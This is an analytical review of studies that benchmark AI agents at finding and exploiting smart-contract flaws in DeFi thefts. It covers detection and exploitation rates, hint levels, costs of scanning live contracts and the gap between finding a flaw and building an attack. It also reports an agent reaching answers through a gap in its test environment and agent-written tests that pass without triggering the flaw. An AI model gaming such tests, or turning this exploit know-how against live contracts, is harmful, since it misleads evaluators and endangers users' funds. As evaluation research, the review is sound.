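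They then collected 22 real thefts. Each involved one severe logic flaw, code that was public or recoverable, and an attack that could be reproduced on a fork. They say all 22 took place after mid-February 2026 and are therefore outside the training data of every model tested.

At least two of the thefts seem to be older than that. BBH Guild's *2026 Incidents* (2026) dates the attack on SynapLogic, a gaming project, to 20 January, before the release of any model in the incident test. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) dates an attack involving two tokens, AFX and AHT, to 10 February, and this appears to be the AFX/AHT case in the set. The set is not quite as clean as the paper suggests, but no agent detected either flaw, so the early dates cannot have inflated any agent's score.

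### Which flaws the agents caught

Of the eight agents that took the detection test, all or nearly all caught the flaws in six of the thefts. Each of these flaws was confined to a single function and involved a clear mistake in the arithmetic or the order of operations. One was an unchecked overflow in a multiplication. Another let the sale of a token alter the reserves of an exchange pool.

The second example belongs to the same broad category as the XDK theft, and seeing why it matters requires knowing how pools set prices. Yet it was among the easiest for agents. Many tokens had failed in this way by 2026, and the mistake is visible in one function. These two facts seem to have mattered more than the need for economic reasoning.

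At the other extreme, every agent missed four flaws, and only one agent in eight caught each of another five. According to Peng and colleagues, these flaws typically involved several contracts, or trust in another project that the code relied on. The AFX/AHT case fits that description. One contract withdrew all the AFX that a second contract held, as if all of it had come from the purchase just made, and a third address lost funds as a result. BlockSec calls this flawed business logic.

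Other cases don't fit so well. By BBH Guild's account, SynapLogic paid referral rewards to a list of addresses without checking for repeats or limiting the total. Protos' *Gmak! Flash loan hack hits DeFi platform Makina for $5M* reports that BlockSec blamed faulty validation. That sounds like a missing check in one function, which is a very local flaw, yet nobody caught it. Peng and colleagues label it a flash-loan flaw that created too many tokens, so they may have had a different part of the incident in mind. Another contract didn't verify who was calling it, and only Opus 4.6 found that flaw. Peng and colleagues treat it as specific to how the project connected to an exchange, but the omission itself is simple.

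They nevertheless include missing access controls among the patterns that agents catch reliably. That claim is too broad, because agents caught some missing checks every time but almost never caught others.

Contest bugs divide in a similar way. All 26 configurations found a flaw in one of the easiest tasks, and these tasks mostly involved missing access controls or simple reentrancy. None found either flaw in a digital wallet called Sequence, where the problem was how the rules for valid signatures interacted across nested calls. Opus 4.6 reported one of the affected features as secure. Sequence has little to do with prices, so needing economic reasoning isn't the only thing that makes a flaw hard for agents to find.

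The flaws in Abracadabra, a lending project, more closely resemble the flash-loan and oracle attacks discussed earlier. Its contest code contained four severe flaws, including one oracle open to manipulation and another that an attacker could distort with a flash loan. Only four of the 26 configurations detected any of these flaws. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified an oracle manipulation flaw. All 26 missed a rounding flaw, where the code rounded down instead of up.

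These detection scores ignore false alarms. An agent that reports 20 problems, three of them real, scores the same as one that reports only those three. The results therefore show which real flaws an agent reported, but a developer might have had trouble telling them from the false alarms.

### How far the rankings moved

The eight agents in the incident test had all taken the contest test too, so their scores can be compared directly.

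| Agent | Contest bugs detected | Incidents detected | Rank on contest bugs, among these eight | Rank on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 13 of 20 (65.0%) | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 11 of 20 (55.0%) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 12 of 22 (54.5%) | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, extra-high effort | 25.0% | 11 of 22 (50.0%) | 5 | 5 |
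| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 10 of 22 (45.5%) | 7 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 9 of 21 (42.9%) | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 6 of 20 (30.0%) | 2 | 8 |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model may reason before it answers. The totals differ because some runs timed out or could not be graded. The scores here are from the paper's results table, but another table in the paper lists a somewhat different group of eight agents for this test.

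Peng and colleagues emphasise two changes in rank between contest bugs and incidents. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from 2nd of 26 agents to last of eight, while GLM-5 went from 25th to 7th. Among the eight agents ranked on both, Gemini's fall is still large, but GLM-5 rose only one place, from last to 7th, by passing Gemini. Its larger apparent rise comes from comparing a field of 26 with a field of eight.

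The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.36, or about 0.79 without Gemini. The contest scores therefore ranked seven of the eight agents fairly well and Gemini very badly. Opus 4.6, which had the top contest score, also did well on the real incidents, but the runner-up did worse than its contest score suggested.

Chance could account for much of this. Gemini detected three fewer incidents than GLM-5, but the four GPT-5.3-Codex entries, which are the same model at different settings, also differ by up to three. More effort did not consistently raise their scores, so much of that difference is probably luck. Even the leader's 13 detections out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82% (standard 95% interval). On contest bugs, Gemini led GLM-5 by 20 flaws, which is hard to put down to luck. The results show that a large lead on contest bugs can disappear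 on real incidents, but 20 incidents are too few to show that GLM-5 is the better detector.

The incident scores also show that success on easy flaws can reveal little about how agents compare. Nearly every agent caught the same six thefts and all of them missed another four, so the differences in score came almost entirely from the other 12. Gemini's total of six is consistent with catching the easy group and almost nothing else, while Opus 4.6 caught more than twice as many. A test containing only the six easy thefts would have rated the two about equally.

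Rankings also differed between tasks within EVMbench. For the 15 configurations that took both tests, the rank correlation between detection and exploitation is about −0.2, so an agent's rank in one was no useful guide to its rank in the other. Gemini 3 Pro was last in detection and tied for fourth in exploitation. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected twice as many flaws but scored 14 points lower on exploitation. The models tested came out within about five months of one another, and agreement between tests tends to be weaker among models of similar age, which is the converse of Epoch AI's caution about wide date ranges.

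The contest scores also poorly predicted the level of the incident scores. Seven of the eight agents detected a larger share of the incidents than of the contest bugs, and GLM-5's rate doubled. If the contest scores had come mainly from memorised audit reports, one would expect lower detection rates on the incidents. However, each incident has one flaw to find, while a contest project has three on average, so an agent that stops after its first discovery loses less on the incidents. In exploitation, the contest scores overestimated the incident scores, and by a much larger margin.

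### No successful attacks in 110 attempts

Five agents (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each tried to exploit all 22 incidents. They had up to six hours per incident and no hints. None of the 110 attempts made a profit.

Peng and colleagues argue that this directly contradicts the claim that discovery is the main bottleneck, because the best agent had detected 65% of the incidents it was graded on. The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because detection and exploitation were separate runs, and agents in the exploitation runs had to find the flaw again. A cleaner test would be to tell each agent what the flaw was and see whether it could build the attack.

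The drop from contest bugs to incidents is too large to be chance. Of the agents with scores on both sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest exploitation score on contest bugs, at 32.0%. If it had kept that rate on the incidents, its chance of failing all 22 would have been about 1 in 5,000. The contest tasks gave partial credit for draining some of the money, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

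Zero successes do not mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent succeeds on a proportion p of incidents like these, and each result is independent of the others, the chance that it fails all 22 is (1 − p)²². The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)²² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/22) ≈ 0.127.

The results are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 13%. An agent that could exploit one incident in ten would still fail on all 22 about 10% of the time, and it could do a lot of damage if someone ran it on thousands of contracts.

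Using all 110 attempts in the same formula would lower the bound to 2.7%, but that would treat the attempts as independent. The five agents attacked the same 22 incidents with the same time limit and through the same intermediary, so an incident that defeats one agent is likely to defeat the others. The detection results show how strong this effect can be, since some flaws were caught by nearly every agent and others by none.

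Statisticians allow for such clustering by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents per incident and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, the 110 attempts count as about 37 independent ones, and the bound is about 8%. If the agents always succeeded or failed together, the attempts would count as only 22, and the bound would return to 13%.

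Any such bound applies only to these agents under these conditions, not to later models, repeated attempts or better scaffolds. Rates are much higher on other benchmarks that give agents more help.

Nearly every agent could detect the flaws behind six of the thefts, but none of the 30 attempts to exploit those flaws produced a profitable attack. The flaws were mostly simple, single-function mistakes, so their depth cannot explain the failures. Peng and colleagues saw agents spend most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a plan, or give up after several failed transactions.

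## Finding a flaw and building the attack

The failure to exploit even the easily detected flaws is hard to reconcile with EVMbench's conclusion that finding flaws is the main bottleneck. The rival view is that building the attack is the bottleneck, because an agent can name a flaw without being able to work out the steps, amounts and timing needed to profit from it.

Each view may be right about different bugs. The chance of a successful attack is the product of two other chances:

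P(attack) = P(find) × P(build | find)

P(build | find) is the chance that the agent builds a working attack on a flaw it has found. The bottleneck is whichever step, finding or building, has the lower chance of success, because perfecting that step would raise the overall success rate more. *CVE-Bench* (2025), an early test on web applications, gives a rough example. Agents succeeded in up to 13% of cases without a description of the flaw and up to 25% with one. If 25% is the chance of building an attack, the chance of finding the flaw was about 52% (13/25). Building was therefore the bottleneck, since perfecting it would have raised the success rate to 52%, compared with 25% for perfect finding. This assumes that the flaws agents miss are no harder to exploit than the ones they find, which may well be false.

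*AgentXploit* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building the attack more directly. It tests agents on 72 flaws in 12 software projects in three ways: finding the flaw only, building an attack on a disclosed flaw, and doing both. The smart contract experiments described below cover only parts of this design.

### Twenty price manipulations

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (Park and Gleason, April 2026) describes an experiment at a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Park and Gleason tested whether a non-expert could carry out a price-manipulation attack with an off-the-shelf agent. They used Codex with GPT-5.4 at a very high effort setting and gave it standard developer tools.

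Park and Gleason tested the agent on 20 Ethereum thefts that DeFiHackLabs classifies as price manipulation, after removing a few misclassified ones. They gave the agent the target contract's address and told it that the flaw involved price manipulation, but not how the flaw worked. An attempt succeeded if it made more than $100 in profit on a fork.

| Condition | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
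|---|---|---|---|
| Later records available | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Later records blocked | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Later records blocked, guidance added | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |

The 50% success rate was misleading because the agent had looked up transactions from after the fork's date, including the thefts themselves, and used them as a template. It still failed in half the cases, even though it could look up the thief's transaction. When Park and Gleason blocked those records, the success rate fell to 10%. In one case, the agent also reached the answer through a gap in the test environment, which they then closed.

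They next gave the agent guidance drawn from the same 20 thefts, and the rate rose from 10% to 70%. The confidence intervals are wide with only 20 cases, but they don't overlap, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Park and Gleason report that the agent correctly identified the core flaw in every case it failed to exploit. They conclude that finding a flaw and building an exploit are "qualitatively different capabilities". In the formula, P(find) was close to 100% and P(build | find) was about 10% without guidance.

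The 10% figure is more reliable than the 100% figure. The agent already knew the class of flaw, which is part of what it would normally have to find in a detection test. Park and Gleason also don't explain how they decided that the agent had identified a flaw, and one of their own examples is doubtful. In some runs, the agent tried one way of moving a price, saw little effect and concluded that the price source was safe, which in an audit would mean missing the flaw.

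In the other reported failures, the agent clearly went wrong in building the attack. In one case, it judged each lending market separately and decided none would repay the cost of the attack. The real attack was profitable only because it combined several markets and contracts. In another, the agent had the right strategy and had measured the limit the contract placed on it, but it underestimated the profit available within that limit and gave up.

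The agent also persisted longer and succeeded more often after Park and Gleason lowered the success threshold from $10,000 to $100. At the higher threshold, it had abandoned attacks that had caused more than $1 million in damage, because it estimated that they would earn less than $10,000. Some of the failures therefore came from poor profit estimates, which conventional software might correct. Researchers had already used an optimiser to find larger profits than the bZx attackers took in 2020, and Park and Gleason suggest giving agents similar tools. These would help less when the agent has missed a combination of contracts, because an optimiser can only improve an existing plan.

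Andreessen Horowitz invests in the cryptocurrency industry, so it benefits if people believe that cheap agents can't easily steal from DeFi. But Park and Gleason also published the 70% result, which is much less comforting.

### Whether the guidance taught a skill

Park and Gleason made sure the guidance covered every type of flaw in the test, to show the most that knowledge could achieve. The agent still failed in 30% of cases, so they argue that the bottleneck is the complexity of multi-step attacks, not knowledge. But in their own results, the agent failed 18 times without guidance and six times with it, which suggests that missing knowledge accounts for about two-thirds of the original failures.

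It is less clear whether that knowledge was a general skill or just answers to the test cases. Park and Gleason wrote the guidance as general patterns to avoid fitting it to particular thefts, but they drew those patterns from the test cases. A fairer test would be to write the guidance from 19 of the thefts, try the agent on the twentieth, and repeat this for each theft. If the success rate stayed near 70%, the agent would have learned something that applies to other thefts. Park and Gleason acknowledge that they would need more experiments to know whether the guidance works on other projects.

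An attacker is somewhere between the 10% and 70% conditions. They can't read the post-mortem of a theft that hasn't happened, but they can read about similar thefts, and many projects repeat old mistakes. Writing the guidance may not take much expertise, since Park and Gleason had an AI analyse the incidents. The 70% figure may be a fair guide to what a prepared agent can do with a flaw that follows a known pattern, but it is very weak evidence about new kinds of flaws.

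### Past thefts by class of bug

Earlier agents had produced a fair number of exploits without such guidance. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested a system called A1, which gives a language model tools for reading contracts and trying out attacks on a fork. (This Zhou is not the co-founder of BlockSec.) They ran each of six models twice on each of 36 thefts from April 2021 to April 2025. In each run, the agent had up to five attempts and received the result of each before making the next. It was given the contracts to attack but not a description of their flaws.

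Together, the six models exploited the flaws behind 26 of the 36 thefts at least once, including 17 of the 27 in VERITE, an existing benchmark. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, did so for 23 thefts. It succeeded in 54% of its runs, but in only 14% on the first attempt. Five of the 26 exploits made almost no money, but Gervais and Zhou counted them because they involved the right flaw. Under Park and Gleason's $100 rule, the total would be 21.

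In *EVOPOC*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested EvoPoC, a system that also draws on a structured library of knowledge about contracts, flaws and attacks. It exploited 85 of 88 past thefts. That total also seems to combine several models, because single models exploited 69 to 79.

Liang and colleagues don't break down their results by class of bug. But 33 of the thefts in their study also appear in the A1 study, where Gervais and Zhou classified each theft by its underlying flaw. The last column of this table applies those classes to EvoPoC's results.

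| Class | A1, thefts exploited | A1, successful runs | EvoPoC, shared thefts exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool accounting | 6 of 13 | 12% | 13 of 13 |
| Access control | 7 of 9 | 40% | 7 of 8 |
| Contract logic | 6 of 7 | 44% | 6 of 6 |
| Arithmetic | 3 of 3 | 19% | 3 of 3 |
| Oracle or wrong price | 2 of 2 | 38% | 1 of 1 |
| Predictable randomness | 1 of 1 | 8% | 1 of 1 |
| Signature checks | 1 of 1 | 67% | 1 of 1 |

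A1 did worst on pool accounting, the largest class. Most of these thefts involve tokens that disturb a pool's balances, as in the XDK case Wu and colleagues describe, and they usually take several steps and some economic reasoning. A1's runs succeeded more than three times as often on access control, which fits the idea that success on simple bugs overstates ability on complex ones. But the evidence is thin, because runs on the same theft aren't independent, and the difference between success on 6 of 13 pool accounting thefts and 7 of 9 access control thefts could easily be chance.

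The 38% for oracle and price flaws comes from only two thefts and doesn't demonstrate skill at price manipulation. A1's exploits of one of them made no money. In the other, a contract exchanged ether for a bitcoin-linked token one for one, as if they had the same value. Someone has to know roughly what each is worth to see the mistake, but it is visible in one place.

Seven of the ten thefts A1 never exploited were pool-accounting cases. Gervais and Zhou found that success in these often required a non-obvious order of steps or exact amounts. Other attempts failed because the agent looked for the wrong kind of exchange, or because the attack needed time to pass between steps, which the test did not easily allow.

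A1 also had trouble finding the flaw. Gervais and Zhou describe its attempts in four of the seven pool-accounting cases as often or typically off track, meaning that the agent was pursuing the wrong idea. Park and Gleason, by contrast, say their agent always found the flaw. A1's models were older, and nobody had told them to look for price manipulation.

Some of A1's successes may have come from memory. Gervais and Zhou took eight contracts that a model had exploited on its first attempt and removed the code of every function, leaving details such as the contract's name and address. In most cases, the models could no longer identify the flaw. But o3-pro still gave the exact error in Uranium, an exchange robbed in 2021, which could only have come from its training data. Uranium accounts for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million that A1 "stole", so the revenue figure is poor evidence of skill.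 The test can also miss memorisation, because a model might recognise a contract only when given the code.

EvoPoC did not have this weakness on pool accounting. Liang and colleagues report that, with both systems using o3, EvoPoC exploited 29 of 31 shared thefts and A1 exploited 15. The only shared theft that EvoPoC never exploited was SafeMoon, a token with a missing check that let anyone create or destroy coins. A1 exploited it in five of 12 runs. Liang and colleagues explain that EvoPoC focused on a different risk in the contract. A system can therefore succeed on every case in a harder class and still miss a simple bug, though this is a single example.

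EvoPoC's revenue figures also need caution. Liang and colleagues report that it took $63.8 million from Uwerx, a token from which the real attacker stole about $321,000. It is hard to see how an attack on the same contracts could have yielded 200 times as much. This one case makes up more than half of EvoPoC's claimed total of $116.2 million and accounts for most of its claimed 8.5-fold revenue lead over A1. If the figure is wrong, that alone would not change the number of cases EvoPoC exploited.

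### Knowledge for finding and for building

Liang and colleagues also ran EvoPoC with parts of its library removed, using GPT-5 on the same 88 thefts. They recorded detection and exploitation separately, so their results are the most direct evidence on the dispute.

| Knowledge available | Flaws detected | Flaws exploited | Exploited, as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, flaws and attacks | 82 | 69 | 84% |
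| Contracts and flaws only | 80 | 1 | 1% |
| Attacks only | 17 | 11 | 65% |
| None | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Knowledge about contracts and flaws helped the system find flaws, and knowledge about attacks helped it exploit them. Without the attack knowledge, detection barely changed but exploitation almost disappeared. The detection scores alone, 82 and 80, would have made the two versions look equally capable.

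The bottom row is suspiciously low, however. One of the 88 thefts involved a token that let anyone create new coins. A1 had exploited that flaw in 11 of 12 runs with older models and no comparable library, so GPT-5 should have managed at least that one. Removing the library probably disabled other parts of EvoPoC too, because its design relies on it. The table shows how much EvoPoC depends on its library, but it probably understates what GPT-5 could do without one.

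In a smaller experiment, Liang and colleagues divided the task into stages, which makes it easier to see where a model fails. They tested GPT-5 on a token that handled its transfer fees badly, five times without the extra knowledge and five times with it. Without the knowledge, GPT-5 recognised the price-manipulation flaw in all five runs but explained its cause correctly in only three, and it never produced a workable plan or a working attack. With the knowledge, it explained the cause and planned the attack in all five runs and completed the attack in four.

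The middle stage matters for the dispute because a model can correctly flag a contract as open to price manipulation without understanding why it is. A loose grader would count that as a discovery. Some apparent failures to build an attack may then come from an incomplete understanding of the flaw. This may have happened when Park and Gleason's agent recognised that a price could be manipulated but tried the wrong way to move it.

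EvoPoC's knowledge library is also a better test of transfer than Park and Gleason's guidance, because Liang and colleagues say they built it from material separate from the test cases. Four of the thefts happened after the training cutoff they give for GPT-5. EvoPoC exploited all four with the library and none without it. Two happened in late 2025, after GPT-5's release, so the model can't have learned of them in training.

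Separate thefts can still share a pattern, so the library may well describe attacks that closely resemble the test cases. Flaws that nobody had reported before are stronger evidence. EvoPoC reported 21 of these in a bug bounty programme, and developers confirmed or fixed 16. Of those 16, two were of high severity, 11 medium and three low, and the rewards totalled $2,900. One medium-severity flaw was in a contract that issued tokens against deposits but ignored the fees that some deposited tokens charge on each transfer, so it gradually owed more than it held. Spotting this takes some economic reasoning, so EvoPoC can do more than repeat old thefts, though the rewards suggest that most of its finds were modest.

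### Simple bugs in small contracts

For shallow bugs, the best test of building an attack without having to find the flaw is *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, July 2026). Its system, KASS, received the type and location of each flaw in 104 contracts from SmartBugs-Curated, a standard academic collection. The contracts are small, with class averages ranging from 44 to 130 lines. An attack had to run and trigger the flaw, but it did not have to make a profit.

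| Class | Contracts | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with KASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 31 | 4 | 29 |
| Arithmetic | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Denial of service | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Unchecked calls | 52 | 17 | 49 |
| Total | 104 | 35 (34%) | 98 (94%) |

GPT-5.1's scores understate its ability because it refused 51% of the requests on safety grounds. Most of the relevant refusals concerned reentrancy, where it declined 23 of the 31 cases. Of the cases it attempted, it succeeded in half of the reentrancy ones and 11 of the 14 arithmetic ones, so refusals explain much of the apparent gap between those classes.

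KASS owes much of its success to running its attacks and correcting them. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues removed its ability to repair code after a failed test, its success rate with GPT-5.1 fell from 94% to 22%. GPT-5.1 alone reached 34%, although the two tests asked for somewhat different outputs. KASS also consults a library of audit reports, but the researchers did not test it without the library, so we can't tell how much that knowledge contributed. Their results give no reason to think it was enough without repeated testing.

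On the same contracts, Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, succeeded in 20% of cases with the model DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 85% for KASS with that model. Claude Code often wrote tests that set up the contract or printed messages without ever triggering the flaw. KASS had the same problem with two of 11 contracts listed in public vulnerability databases, where its tests passed without calling the faulty function. It exploited the other nine. The researchers caught these cases by checking the results by hand, and fully automatic grading might have missed them.

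In one of KASS's remaining failures, a contract allowed withdrawals only after a delay, and the agent planned an attack that did everything at once. The flaw was ordinary reentrancy, but the attack needed a step that the usual pattern doesn't include.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues leave flaws such as oracle manipulation to future work, so the 94% result doesn't directly measure performance on those flaws. It doesn't predict success even on simple bugs in working projects, where Peng and colleagues' agents failed. Those agents had to find the flaw themselves and take money from a live system's contracts, whereas KASS started with a known flaw and worked on small contracts.

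### Which bottleneck applies to which bugs

A shallow flaw can require a difficult attack. One of the thefts in A1's test involved sgETH, a token with a function that let anyone take control of the contract. The flaw was obvious, but in the run that Gervais and Zhou describe, the agent could not at first turn the stolen tokens into ether because no exchange pool would buy them, and it had to find another way to cash out. o3 and o3-pro succeeded in all four of their runs on this theft, while the four weaker models failed in all eight of theirs. The stronger models did better here because they could build the attack, even though the bug was very simple.

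For familiar kinds of price manipulation, building the attack is also more likely to be the bottleneck than finding the flaw. Park and Gleason's agent and EvoPoC both identified many flaws that they could exploit only after being given more knowledge, with no change to the underlying model. A low exploitation score may therefore understate what the same model could do with better preparation.

Finding the flaw is the main obstacle when it has no familiar form, like Redacted Cartel's allowance error, or when it depends on an interaction that the agent never considers, as in the Sequence wallet. This is true even when the attack would take only a few steps.

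## Why published exploit rates disagree

Studies of real thefts published between December 2025 and the middle of 2026 differ widely on how often an agent can build a working attack. Xiao, Killian and colleagues reported a success rate of over 55% on SCONE-bench, a benchmark they developed with Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Peng and colleagues reported 0%, Park and Gleason reported 10% without added guidance, and CyberChainBench reported about 44% for GPT-5.5.

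### What SCONE-bench found

SCONE-bench contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base, a smaller blockchain that runs the same kind of code. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, the collection behind CyberChainBench. Three language models judged whether an agent could have carried out each theft, which ruled out those that relied on stolen keys or deceiving staff. The researchers settled disagreements by hand.

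The agent receives the flawed contract's address and source code, along with details such as its token balances. It has an hour to find the flaw and exploit it on a fork of the blockchain. It succeeds if it makes a net gain of at least 0.1 ether (or 0.1 BNB on BNB Chain), a threshold Xiao and colleagues set to exclude trivial trading gains.

Ten models each had eight attempts at every one of the 405 contracts. Together, they exploited 207 (51%), taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. A contract counted as exploited if any of up to 80 attempts succeeded. Many of the real thefts were also old enough that the models' training data could have included accounts of them.

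The team addressed the second problem by looking separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. The cutoff was June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the others. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these later cases, just under 56%, which implies a total of 34. Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of the 20 that fell after its cutoff. The models succeeded at least as often on the later thefts as on the full set, so memorization doesn't seem to explain the result, although the later thefts may have been easier.

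Xiao and colleagues infer that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own, but their data don't support so broad a claim. The 34 cases include only exploits that volunteers chose to reconstruct and that passed the filter for being within reach. A result from so few cases is also compatible with a rate anywhere from about 39% to 71%.

### Revenue and complexity

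The three models took up to $4.6 million from the 19 later cases. Xiao and colleagues prefer dollars to success rates because attackers care about money, and because two agents can exploit the same flaw and take very different amounts. On a token called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 searched more thoroughly for other places with the same weakness.

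However, FPC and one other case, WebKeyDAO, supplied 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 cases together brought in about $370,000, an average of roughly $22,000. FPC alone accounts for nearly all of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took. WebKeyDAO's developers had misconfigured some settings, which doesn't sound like a deep flaw.

Those two cases also affect the trend. Xiao and colleagues report that revenue doubled every 1.3 months over a year, rising from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Without the two cases, and with the same starting figure, the final figure would have been about $370,000 and the doubling time about two months, which is still very fast. The share of cases exploited rose from 2% to 56% over the same year, which is better evidence of general improvement, even though the 56% combines three models.

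The team also checked whether complex contracts led to larger thefts. For 48 contracts exploited since January 2025, they measured code length, number of functions, branching and nesting, and reliance on other code. None correlated meaningfully with the money taken. The coefficients ran from −0.02 to −0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The time between a contract's deployment and the attack also made little difference. Resupply, a lending project, lost $9.6 million within about two and a half hours of deployment. Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attack's revenue depends mainly on how much money the contract holds at the time.

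A sample of 48 is too small to rule out a modest correlation, up to about 0.3 in either direction. The measures also describe the contract's code instead of the flaw, so a one-line mistake in a long contract counts as more complex than a bad interaction between two short contracts. The finding concerns how much the real thieves earned, not how often agents succeeded, so it is not evidence that agents handle deep flaws as well as shallow ones. But it does make rising revenue a poor sign of progress on deep flaws, because an agent could double its total by exploiting one simple bug in a rich contract.

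### A scan of 2,849 live contracts

Revenue from the benchmark overstates a real attacker's profit, because the benchmark uses contracts already known to be vulnerable, while an attacker would also have to pay to search contracts that turn out to be sound. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, on a simulated copy of the blockchain. They selected these from 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Chain between April and October 2025, keeping recently traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges.

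Both models found the same two new flaws. One was a missing read-only restriction, which let a function change records when it should only have reported a figure. The other was a missing check on who could collect fees. Both flaws are local and of a familiar kind, and recognising them takes little economic reasoning. An ethical hacker rescued the money exposed by the first. Four days after the models found the second, a thief independently used it to take about $1,000.

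The two exploits were worth $3,694 together, and the GPT-5 run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The search therefore roughly broke even, with a profit of $218 before counting labor. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost to fall because an attacker could filter the contracts better and newer models need fewer tokens (the units of text that developers bill for) per successful exploit. That number fell by about two-thirds over six months of Claude releases.

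The scan's two finds in 2,849 contracts can't be compared with the other exploit rates, because nobody knows how many of the contracts were exploitable. Both models may have missed deep flaws. The scan also examined token contracts, most of them probably small, rather than the lenders and exchanges where flash-loan and oracle attacks have done most of their damage. It is good evidence that agents can find new shallow bugs cheaply, but it doesn't show whether they can find deep ones.

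### How the four tests differed

The studies gave agents very different amounts of help.

| Condition | SCONE-bench, later thefts | EVMbench re-evaluation, incidents | a16z crypto, no guidance | CyberChainBench, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 19 of 34 (56%) | 0 of 110 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 43.7% of the thieves' profit, on average |
| Models | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, from August to November 2025 | five models from February 2026 | GPT-5.4 | ten configurations, the best with GPT-5.5 |
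| Hints | the flawed contract, its code and balances | none | the target contract and the class of flaw | the class of flaw and the function |
| Starting capital | 1,000,000 ether or BNB | agents obtain the tokens they need | unspecified | unspecified |
| Attempts | eight per model, three models pooled | one per agent | one result per theft | repeated tries, best one counts |
| Time limit | 60 minutes | 6 hours | unspecified | 30 minutes |
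| Profit bar | 0.1 ether or BNB | any net profit | $100 | none, with partial credit |
| Protection against leaked answers | thefts after the training cutoff | thefts mostly after the models' release | later records blocked | restricted network access |

Hints raise scores, and they probably help most with deep flaws. SCONE-bench gives agents the addresses of the contracts that contain each flaw. When a flaw is in a single function, the agent still has to find that function, but when it involves several contracts, the addresses show which ones to consider together, which may be the hardest part. SCONE-bench also supplies balances and exchange details at the start, whereas Peng and colleagues' agents had to collect this information themselves.

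SCONE-bench gives agents starting capital worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even in BNB, the cheaper of the two currencies. An agent with that much money seldom needs a flash loan. Real attackers borrowed the money for most price manipulations, so the capital can remove a step from most of these attacks. The agent also doesn't have to finish within one transaction, which a flash loan would require. Some of the resulting attacks might have been impossible for a real attacker, because lending pools may not have had that much to lend.

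None of the four studies ran the same agent with and without the capital, so it is hard to say how much the capital matters. Peng and colleagues list flash loans among the steps their agents failed to chain together, which suggests removing the need to borrow would help. But borrowing is a routine step with many published examples, so a strong agent may manage it easily.

Repeated attempts can make a much larger difference. If an agent has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

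1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 10% and k at 8, this comes to 57%, so repetition alone could raise Park and Gleason's rate to SCONE-bench's. But 57% is an upper limit, because if the agent always solved the same 10% of thefts and never solved the rest, its rate after eight attempts would still be 10%.

Real agents fall somewhere in between. In Gervais and Zhou's study of 36 thefts, o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its runs. If its two runs per theft had been independent, it should have exploited 79% of the thefts at least once, but it exploited 64%. Pooling all six models raised that to 72%. In SCONE-bench, Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts helped newer models less than older ones, which tend to need several tries to find a good approach. Pooling several models doesn't explain the 56% either, since Opus 4.5 alone reached 65% on its smaller set of cases. Pooling probably matters more for the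 207 of 405, where ten models contributed.

The study with the longest time limit had no successes and the one with the shortest had many, although a short limit should lower scores. In CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues saw agents make no profit for long stretches, then reach nearly the full amount within a few steps once they understood the flaw. An agent that runs out of time just before that point scores zero instead of succeeding, so time limits probably penalise slower models most. Time limits can't account for the failures in Peng and colleagues' test.

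The profit bars don't explain the ranking either, because Peng and colleagues had the lowest bar. A high bar can keep an agent from attempting an exploit, as Park and Gleason found when they lowered theirs from $10,000, but all the bars in the table are small compared with a typical theft. CyberChainBench's figure measures something different because it includes partial credit. GPT-5.5 may have fully matched the thief's profit in 44% of cases, or it may have made some money in many more but less than the thief in most of them.

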